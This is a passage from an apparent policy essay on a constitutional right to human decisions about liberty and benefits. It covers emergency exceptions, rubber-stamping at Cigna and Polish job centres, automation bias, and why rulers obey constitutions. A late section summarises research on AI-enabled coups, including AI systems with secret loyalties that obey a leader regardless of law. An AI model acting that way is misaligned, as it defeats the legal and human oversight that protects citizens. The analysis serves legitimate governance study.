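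The first decree also suspended freedom of association, which the legislature later restored. Three guarantees remain suspended: the right to a defence, the privacy of communications, and the limit on detention before a hearing, which went from 72 hours to 15 days. By November the government had reported more than 93,694 arrests and 12,500 convictions, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Bukele has said the authorities released 8,000 innocent people. Human-rights groups have documented at least 488 deaths in custody (AP, 2026).

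Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that judges were holding initial hearings for as many as 500 detainees at once. In an eight-hour hearing of that size, each person would get less than a minute. A July 2023 law then allowed courts to try up to 900 defendants together. Prosecutors have opened 593 cases, which would average about 145 defendants each if they covered everyone arrested and not released as innocent.

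A human judge presides over each hearing, but it is hard to see how that judge could have "considered the case" of every defendant, as the sample clause requires. Another reform lets courts conceal judges' identities, which would breach the clause's "identified" requirement. Both changes came through ordinary legislation, so they will remain in force if the state of exception ends. Ending it would not automatically free the detainees either, as the criminologist Misael Rivas points out in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026).

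The policy is understandably popular. A governing-party legislator put the homicide rate at 1.3 per 100,000 people, and a university poll found that 68.9 per cent of Salvadorans wanted further extensions, according to Infobae's *El Salvador extiende el régimen de excepción por 30 días más* (2026). But the government treats the fall in killings as proof that the measure works, and any remaining gang activity as proof that the danger continues. A rise in killings would presumably justify an extension too. It is hard to imagine what evidence would persuade this legislature that the circumstances had ended.

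### An override that needs no emergency

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets legislatures override some Charter rights for five years. They need only a simple majority and don't have to claim a threat to the nation. Quebec used the clause in 2019 to protect Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work.

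On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly invoked section 33, the notwithstanding clause. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) explains that three judges thought a legislature only had to meet the formal requirements, while three others thought it could not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently. The seventh left that question open.

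Four judges also said that courts may declare that a protected law violates rights, even though the law stays in force. The court made no such declaration about Bill 21, and Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four opinions form a binding ruling. The court will consider the question again in March 2027, in a case from Saskatchewan.

Section 33 cannot override every right. The judges unanimously struck down Bill 21's requirement that members of Quebec's legislature uncover their faces, because it violated the right to serve in a legislature, which is exempt from section 33. The sample clause's protection would therefore depend on where it was placed in Canada's constitution. Most constitutional amendments need the approval of the federal Parliament and seven provinces with at least half the population. But if the clause were among the Charter's legal rights,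 which section 33 does cover, a single province could override it for its own laws by a simple majority in its legislature.

Quebec renewed its declaration in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. The law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron says in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* that fear of voters once made governments reluctant to use section 33 at all, but they have used it more often since the taboo ended. Voters can still punish governments that use it, and Ontario repealed a protected law in 2022 after a public backlash.

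### Exceptions written into the law

Some laws on automated decisions contain permanent exceptions. Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU or member states restrict the rights in Article 22 by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. The permitted purposes include national security, but also tax, public budgets and social security. A government could cite social security to let machines refuse benefits, although it would have to defend the restriction in court.

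The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor uses them. Its rules on human oversight therefore don't cover software that an intelligence service uses only to choose whom to detain for national security. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI similarly lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

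These exclusions exist because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and because some governments would probably have refused to sign the convention without one. But a government that relies on an exclusion has no duty under the law in question to notify other states, justify each measure or eventually restore the right, as a derogating government must. It can keep the system in place for decades.

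Courts can sometimes question a government's claim that national security exempts it from a law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that Britain could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it ordered telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk. The AI Act's national security exclusion is harder for judges to review because it depends on how the state uses a system, which the public may never learn.

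### Threats that leave no time for a person

Some threats move too fast for human decisions, as defenders of these exceptions often argue. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies use guns that can fire automatically. Security software blocks intrusions into computer networks without human approval. The sample clause would normally allow both, because neither deprives a person of liberty, livelihood or a benefit.

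For decisions the clause covers, the argument for an emergency exception is sound only if serious harm would occur before a person could decide and someone can undo the machine's action soon afterwards. Automatically locking a laboratory door during a suspected theft of a dangerous virus might qualify, even if it traps an innocent worker for an hour. A prison sentence would not, because the defendant is usually already in custody, so taking a few more days to decide puts the public in no new danger.

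Human judgment can help even when there are only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. People under pressure can also fail badly. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

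Military competition could make a temporary need for speed permanent. If one country lets machines choose targets, its rival has less time to respond and a reason to automate too. Neither country can then safely be the first to restore human decisions, and no armistice or election marks the end of the emergency.

The government may also create the need itself. If it arrests tens of thousands of people in a few months, its courts will fall behind, and it can then claim that only software can clear the cases in time. El Salvador responded to such a backlog with longer detention and group hearings, but a government with capable software could let the software decide the cases. Hiring judges or arresting fewer people would also solve the problem.

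The AI Act contains a better model, in its rules on live facial recognition by police. In an urgent case, officers may start using the system without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. Drafters could add a comparable exception to the sample clause:

> If waiting for a human decision would probably cause death or serious injury, a machine may impose a temporary restriction on a person. The restriction ends after 24 hours unless an identified human has considered the case and confirmed the restriction.

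Under this rule, the government would have to release people when it had too few officials, instead of detaining them longer, so it would have a reason to hire more. But after a major attack, overwhelmed authorities might have to release someone dangerous.

### Expiry dates and rising majorities

El Salvador's experience suggests that automatic expiry achieves little when the same majority can renew the emergency every month. Expiry still forces a public vote, which may help where a government fears losing its majority or its popularity.

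A state of emergency is harder to extend if later extensions require larger majorities. South Africa's constitution allows a first extension by a simple majority of the National Assembly, but requires 60 per cent for any later one. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the requirement in stages from a simple majority to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent.

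El Salvador's first decree passed with 67 of the legislature's 84 votes. South Africa's rule would not have stopped its renewals, but Ackerman's final stage would have required 68 votes, so the emergency would have ended in 2022 if nobody had changed sides. By 2026, after the legislature had shrunk and Bukele's party had won another election, supporters had 57 of 60 votes, enough to meet any of these thresholds.

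A high threshold also lets a small minority end an emergency during a real war, and a government in that position might ignore the rule. It would be safer to make the part of the clause on imprisonment impossible to suspend. For the rest of the clause, each renewal of a suspension could require a larger majority than the last, and courts could review whether the emergency still existed.

Drafters should also set an expiry date for decisions machines make during an emergency. Otherwise the power to automate could lapse while the decisions stayed in force, leaving people without their benefits or jobs. Each decision could expire 30 days after the emergency ends unless an official who is free to reverse it has reconsidered the case.

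## Human sign-off without human judgment

A government can leave the sample clause fully in force and still let machines decide. Suppose it asks one official to approve a program's results in 1,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 28.8 seconds for each case. Even so, she is identified, she has looked at every case, and the law allows her to depart from any result.

If a file takes 20 minutes to read, she would need about 42 working days to read all 1,000. She could read ten of them properly today, but that would leave only 17 seconds for each of the others. A court might well rule that 17 seconds is too short to have "considered the case". But every order carries the same signature, so the paperwork doesn't show which ten files she read properly.

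### Insurance doctors and Polish clerks

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer may reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, dealt with this rule. A program called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 of them.

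One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna wrote to him that the test was medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

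Polish job centres had a similar problem for different reasons. From 2014 they used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third landed in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and that they had no right of appeal. Clerks were supposed to have the final say, and the software let them reject the computer's choice. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

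Offices varied around that average. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. The court objected that the government, not parliament, had chosen which data to use, so it didn't have to decide whether the clerks were really making the decisions.

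### Why reviewers go along with the machine

Caseload is the cause a government can control most easily. In early 2022, Cigna's targets allowed its doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. Colleagues told one of the doctors, Debby Day, that they couldn't do the job well in that time. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if there were enough reviewers to check every decision faithfully, nobody would need the automation. This goes a little too far, since software could still gather documents and do calculations. But a ministry that automates to save on salaries will be reluctant to hire the reviewers back.

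Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, and it can affect even people who have plenty of time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would use a system that is wrong so often, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice.

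A reviewer may also lack the information she needs to disagree. Cigna's doctors reportedly saw no patient records. Explaining the machine's result doesn't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. In many systems the software also chooses which results a person sees, a problem *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines. The sample clause avoids the worst form of this problem by requiring a person to decide every loss. But a program that marks 50 of the 1,000 cases as "complex" still largely determines where the official spends her time.

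Penalties for disagreeing discourage reviewers who do notice an error. Polish clerks feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a profile they had changed, whereas nobody would blame them for accepting the computer's. Cigna threatened to dismiss Day, who worked more slowly than her targets required. Under Nevada's plan for AI-assisted appeals over unemployment benefits, the department will investigate whenever a human referee disagrees with the AI's recommendation, according to Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025). The department may only want to find faults in the software, but a referee with a long queue has a reason to avoid investigations.

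Finally, people lose skills they no longer use. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, reviewers become less able to catch a machine's errors the longer they work with it.

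### Experiments on correcting AI errors

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether trained professionals resist a biased machine. The researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some received advice from a program designed to be fair, others from one that favoured men and Germans, and a third group had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. In later interviews, the participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

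Reviewers catch some types of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

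Two experiments are more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and a wrong judgment for correct advice in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate is not comparable with the radiologists'. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their performance worse when they did. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

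*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. So experienced officials may do better than many experiments suggest. But the Cigna doctors were also experts, and expertise can't help much when a decision takes 1.2 seconds. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled studies use artificial tasks. None of these experiments tested officials whose government wanted them to agree with the system.

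### Green's argument that oversight makes bad systems respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking that any of these policies expect of them. He says the policies therefore make matters worse, because a legislature worried about a faulty algorithm adopts it on the promise of a human check when it might otherwise have rejected it.

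Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to change sentences, he argues, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

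Human oversight also shifts blame from the algorithm to the people using it. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that human oversight of it works, and to win public approval before using it.

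This criticism also applies to the sample clause, since a minister could defend a harsh algorithm by saying that the constitution guarantees a human decision. Green's own evidence is somewhat mixed, however. He notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. He also asks whether people correct mistakes, whereas the refusal argument requires only that some officials reject orders they find abhorrent. An official who is bad at spotting statistical errors may still refuse to jail a journalist, but in 28.8 seconds she may not learn that the prisoner is one.

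### How courts and regulators look behind the signature

The EU's Court of Justice addressed one form of empty compliance in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The agency argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would not count as the decider.

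By the same reasoning, Doug Straub's case-mix index in Nebraska would count as the decision, whoever signed the order. This might help him little under the GDPR, because Article 22 has exceptions, and when one applies, the safeguard is often another human who may defer to the same number. Under the sample clause, the cut itself would be unlawful. A government could try to avoid the SCHUFA reasoning by combining several scores so that officials don't rely strongly on any one of them. Courts should then ask how much the officials rely on the scores together.

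Data-protection regulators have tried to define meaningful human involvement, and Green draws three requirements from their guidance and similar documents. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to disagree, understand how the system works, and consider all relevant information. Britain's Information Commissioner said in 2020 that a decision isn't exempt from Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. *Better together* explains that the EU's AI Act will also require people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand and respond to anomalies.

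Courts can apply such tests to real workplaces. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's deactivation of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

Australian law gives "consider" an even stricter meaning. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider objections to a bridge near a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary of them. The judges ruled that he had to know their contents and form his own view. Pasquale uses the case to argue that an official may not leave this thinking to an AI, although he accepts that a minister needn't read every page of a 700-page submission. If courts read the sample clause this way, approving a machine's summary of Straub's file would breach it. A claimant would still have to prove that the official did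 this. Journalists learned of Cigna's 1.2 seconds from internal spreadsheets, and few claimants will have evidence like that.

### Strengthening the sample clause against rubber-stamping

Drafters could require a minimum time for each decision. With a 20-minute minimum, 1,000 cases a day would take 42 officials instead of one. But an official can easily leave a file open while doing something else, and extra time doesn't guarantee better work. In Beck and colleagues' raw data, the time workers spent was not correlated with their accuracy, although those who took longer did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The rule is still worth having, because each additional official is another person who might refuse an order.

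A written reason used to be decent evidence that an official had thought about a case, but software can now write one. Nevada hopes its system, which drafts a recommendation and the analysis behind it, will cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Some agencies also demand a written reason only from officials who override the machine, which makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. A better rule would make the official record her provisional decision and reason before she sees the machine's result. Green counts this method among the more promising ones. An official could still enter "refuse" every time without reading anything, but an inspector could at least spot that pattern.

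The clause already requires that officials have the power to depart from a system's result. Supervisors can make that power worthless without changing the law, for instance by promoting only officials who keep up with their targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that, where an employer measures speed, overriding a system should not harm an official's career. Drafters could ban penalties for departing from a result and let an independent body handle promotions. A government might still move officials who override the system to other work and give an innocent explanation.

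Seeded test cases offer more direct evidence. An inspector hides files with known errors among the real ones and counts how many the officials catch. A government that runs its own tests can warn the office in advance, or plant swapped digits, which people usually notice, and leave out the conceptual errors they usually miss. An independent inspector should therefore choose the errors and the dates. But the legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, points out that the people who want such audits often lack the power to impose them.

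Walter (2023) recommends that governments stop relying on human oversight if tests show it doesn't work. Under the sample clause they couldn't remove the human, so if an office failed the test, the sensible response would be to withdraw the machine's recommendations until the office passed. Passing wouldn't show that officials would refuse an unjust order that contains no error, because the tests measure only whether they find errors the inspector has defined.

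Publishing how often officials disagree with the machine is easy, but the figure means little on its own. In the following invented example, three offices each decide 10,000 cases and overrule the machine in 1 per cent of them.

| Office | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officials, good machine | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
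| Officials who overrule at random, good machine | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Officials who catch only obvious errors, poor machine | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The Polish rate of just under 1 in 100 could have come from any of these offices. Rubber-stamping is the more likely explanation because of the other evidence, such as the clerks' lack of time and the state auditors' finding that the system was ineffective and could discriminate. The same caution applies to Nebraska's 61 upheld determinations.

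A high override rate doesn't prove that people are exercising judgment either. Regulators have warned that they may treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often, which gives an office a reason to overrule it occasionally in unimportant cases. Some overrides also hurt the people concerned. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. The published figures should therefore show how many overrides helped the person and how many were upheld by an independent review, alongside the results of the seeded tests.

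### Who still gets a human decision

People with money and influence often avoid automated treatment altogether. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal attention from a human. Wealthy litigants hire lawyers while others make do with cheap legal software, and social networks give prominent users a human review that ordinary users don't get. One parent she cites described how child-welfare software flags families who use Medicaid for mental-health care but has no record of those who pay a private therapist for the same condition. Lévesque relies on case studies, so she doesn't measure how common this privilege is.

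The sample clause would narrow the gap by giving everyone a human decider, but it wouldn't make the deciders equally attentive. A claimant with a lawyer can submit arguments that an official has to answer, while one without a lawyer gets 28.8 seconds of attention. Van Terheyden had the medical knowledge and persistence to pursue his appeal for months, which Cigna expected few patients to do.

Drafters could require agencies to assign cases to officials at random and to spend the same minimum time on every case of the same type. That would stop an agency from reviewing important people's cases carefully and rushing the rest. But people rich enough never to claim a benefit would still have little personal reason to notice when benefit officials stop reading files, and they often have more say than claimants over how many officials the state employs.

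## Why constitutions bind rulers, and what changes when machines replace workers and soldiers

A two-thirds rule or a court order protects nobody unless the people who command the police and the army accept it. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Levinson (2011) quotes him in *Parchment and Politics* and extends the question to constitutions as a whole. Saying that courts enforce the constitution doesn't answer it, because that doesn't explain why rulers obey the courts.

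In most explanations, a ruler obeys a constitution because he would lose more than he would gain by breaking it. The explanations differ over who would impose that loss. If it would come mainly from the population, a right to a human decision may not survive once machines do most of the work and fighting.

### Resistance when a ruler crosses a clear line

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. If both would turn against him for violating the rights of either, he has good reason to respect the rights of both. But each group loses something by resisting, and neither can remove him alone, so he can rob one group and buy the other's support with part of the proceeds.

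A constitution helps the groups act together by defining violations in advance. Weingast applies the model to seventeenth-century England, where two rival parties, the Whigs and the Tories, disagreed about the limits of royal power until James II alienated both. After his overthrow in 1688, the Declaration of Rights listed things no king could do, making the next violation easier for both parties to recognise.

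Russell Hardin, in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), compares a constitution to the convention of driving on one side of the road. Drivers mostly follow it without police, because driving on the opposite side from everyone else is dangerous. Levinson argues that this works less well for constitutions when the stakes are high, because powerful people then find an interpretation that suits them. People accept the text most readily where agreement matters more than the outcome, as with the date a president's term ends.

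In March 1920, rebel troops in Germany occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but coordinated resistance forced him to give up after four days. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels, but about twelve million workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his authority.

The sample clause is more likely to unite people against open automation than against rubber-stamping. Nearly everyone would recognise a violation if a machine sent people to prison with no judge involved, but it is much harder to see from outside whether an official "considered the case", as Cigna's patients discovered.

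### Institutions people have built their lives around

Levinson adds that people invest in the institutions they live under. Parties organise around an electoral system, lawyers learn a court's procedures, and interest groups learn which officials to approach. All of them would lose something if the constitution fell, so they often defend it even when it produces results they dislike. The Antifederalists, who had opposed the US constitution, soon accepted it, and by 1800 they had won power under it in coalition with some of its original supporters.

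Some laws also give people a reason to defend them. Levinson's example is the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners and lenders protect. The sample clause would similarly give judges and benefit officials a reason to defend it, since their jobs would depend on it.

Levinson thinks these forces protect structures, such as elections and legislatures, better than they protect rights. He calls this judgment credible but admits that nobody has thoroughly demonstrated it, and some rights in the US constitution have kept their core meaning since 1791.

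Limits on power can also benefit the ruler they restrain. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued this in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which appears in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*. The same rule has different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it. English kings had often failed to repay loans on time, so lenders were wary. The crown accepted limits partly because it needed to borrow. Once Parliament controlled the crown's finances after 1688, the government could borrow far more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

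### Concessions that outlast a threat

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson start from a rich elite's fear of revolution. The poor majority can threaten to overthrow the elite only at rare moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could promise to spend more on the poor, but it would have no reason to keep its promise once the threat passed, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote is more credible, because it lets them influence spending even when they can't threaten revolution.

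The elite can also repress the revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it gives up power only if repression would cost more. Machine soldiers would make repression cheaper, and so make the elite less likely to give up power.

Levinson finds a gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why democracy lasts. If the majority is too disorganised in quiet years to hold the elite to a spending promise, it isn't clear how the majority could defend democracy against a takeover. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that parties and voters invest in democratic institutions once those institutions exist, so their explanation depends partly on the investments that Levinson describes.

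### How often governments keep constitutional promises

The average number of rights in a national constitution rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016, according to *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection*. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that constitutions promise with what governments do. Their scores cover protection from abuses such as torture, freedoms such as speech and voting, and social rights such as education, along with the rights of particular groups. A country does worst if it makes many promises and keeps few of them, as Law explains in *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*.

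University of Virginia figures from about 2015 show that 12.3 per cent of the countries whose constitutions ban torture fully uphold the ban. The figure is 26.7 per cent for freedom of expression and 22.9 per cent for a fair trial, which is the closest of these rights to the sample clause. These figures don't prove that the rights have no effect, because full compliance is a demanding standard, and a government that fails to meet it might still torture fewer people than it would without the ban.

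Adding rights may weaken existing ones. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, studied 96 new constitutions adopted between 1946 and 2018. Countries whose constitutions were in the top quarter by number of rights later respected human rights less than the other countries did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Chilton and Versteeg can't rule out that countries with worse prospects write longer lists. But they also describe how Vladimir Putin's government used some rights in Russia's 1993 constitution, including freedom of religion and the protection of children, to justify restricting free speech.

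This tactic interferes with the coordination that Weingast describes, because people can't easily unite against a violation when the government claims to be enforcing another part of the same constitution. The claim that machines would sentence offenders more equally could divide people this way, since many might sincerely agree with it.

In an earlier paper, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg compared two types of political rights in 186 countries. The rights to form trade unions and political parties were linked to better protection in practice, but individual rights, such as free expression, showed no clear link. Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that a union can use its members, money and lawyers to defend the right that allows it to exist.

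The sample clause is an individual right, and many of the people it protects are ill, poor or in prison. Doug Straub's family in Nebraska had to find its own lawyer. Drafters could bring the clause closer to the more successful type by letting disability organisations, trade unions and bar associations sue whenever an agency breaks it. The officials who make the decisions would also have a union, but they might fight harder for their jobs than for the people whose cases they decide.

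### A model of when a ruler breaks the clause

In a simple illustrative model, the ruler breaks the sample clause when the gain from breaking it, *g*, is greater than *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance of coordinated resistance and *L* is the ruler's loss if people withdraw their cooperation.

Suppose the gain is 10 and the loss is 40. If the clause is an ordinary statute that few people have heard of, *q* might be 0.2. The expected loss is then 8, so the ruler breaks the clause. If entrenching it makes a violation more obvious and raises *q* to 0.6, the expected loss is 24 and the ruler complies.

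Now suppose machines do so much of the work that the ruler loses only 10 if the public stops cooperating. Entrenchment raises the expected loss from 2 to 6, which is still less than the gain, so the ruler breaks the clause whether or not it is entrenched.

| Loss from withdrawn cooperation (*L*) | Expected loss without entrenchment (*q* = 0.2) | Expected loss with entrenchment (*q* = 0.6) | Lowest *q* that protects the clause |
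|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8: ruler breaks the clause | 24: ruler complies | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2: ruler breaks the clause | 6: ruler breaks the clause | 1 |

Below a loss of 10, no amount of entrenchment helps, because the chance of resistance can't exceed 1.

The model also gives a rough idea of how long entrenchment might protect the clause. If *L* starts at 40 and falls by a tenth each year, the clause holds for eight years when *q* is 0.6, eleven when it is 0.8, and only thirteen even when resistance is certain.

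All these numbers are invented, and real rulers are less calculating than those in the model. A ruler who could lose his life as well as his office might fear even a small chance of resistance. But machines could change more than *L*. They would raise *g* if they made automated government more profitable, and surveillance could lower *q* by finding the organisers of a strike before it began.

### The sceptical argument

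The model leads to an argument that legal protection will fail when it matters most:

1. Rulers respect a right only while violating it would cost them more than they would gain.
2. Most of that cost comes from the public, which can withhold its work, taxes, military service and obedience.
3. Automation removes the ruler's need for these things.
4. Once it has, an entrenched right won't stop a ruler who wants to violate it.

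*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of the third premise. States have depended on citizens for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who interpret and apply the law. If companies run by AI produce most of the wealth, a government can tax their profits and has less reason to educate its people or keep them content. If machines do the policing, nobody in the security forces can refuse an order, and a government may be able to stop protests before they grow.

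This can happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect each ministry and company to replace people with machines because the machines are cheaper or better, and they expect states that hold back to fall behind their rivals. They list mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies but think such limits will mostly be "stopgaps". The incentive to get around a limit grows with the disadvantage it creates.

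Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to join them or stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose weapons and administration ran on AI might need very few people. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that obey one leader whatever the law says, systems whose makers have given them secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI.

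The sample clause would not forbid machine soldiers, because it covers who decides to imprison someone, not who makes the arrest. A human judge could sign each warrant while robots carried it out. If the judge refused, the ruler could order the robots to make the arrest anyway, and would no longer need a policeman willing to act without a warrant.

Germany offers a small parallel for what happens when workers are easy to replace. In July 1932, twelve years after Kapp's defeat, Chancellor Franz von Papen deposed the government of Prussia, the country's largest state. No general strike followed. More than five million Germans were out of work, so union leaders feared that employers would replace the strikers. They had other reasons to hold back, including recent election losses and fear of the army. Prussia's ministers went to court instead and won a partial victory in October, but Papen's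 appointees stayed in control.

### Habit and legitimacy

Rulers don't calculate what they would lose by every violation, and many never seriously consider one. The law professor Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argues that people also keep to a constitution because they feel morally obliged to accept what the community has decided. If he is right, a ruler raised in a constitutional country might keep respecting the sample clause even once they had little to lose by breaking it.

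American presidents served no more than two terms from 1797 until 1940, although no law prevented a third. Presidents who wanted more met resistance, so habit alone may not explain this. Ulysses Grant failed to win his party's nomination in 1880, and Theodore Roosevelt lost the election of 1912. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom easily because enough voters wanted him to stay. It is hard to tell from this record how much of the restraint came from conscience.

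Levinson doubts that a sense of obligation is enough to bind rulers. A conscientious ruler may think something else matters more than the law, as Lincoln did when he exceeded his constitutional powers to save the Union. Every successor also has to show the same moral restraint. If nine rulers in ten would restrain themselves, the chance that ten in a row would do so is about 35 per cent.

A stronger reply to the sceptic is that many people already have rights without being able to withhold anything a ruler needs. Straub can't strike or serve in the army, yet Nebraska paid for his own aide for twenty years. Part of the reason is that he shares his rights with people who do have power. His father votes and pays taxes, and any worker could become disabled. The sceptic can accept this and answer that the protection would disappear if nobody had any power. Still, Straub's case suggests that rights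 depend less on usefulness than the sceptic's argument implies, and that people's rights could outlast their usefulness for some time.
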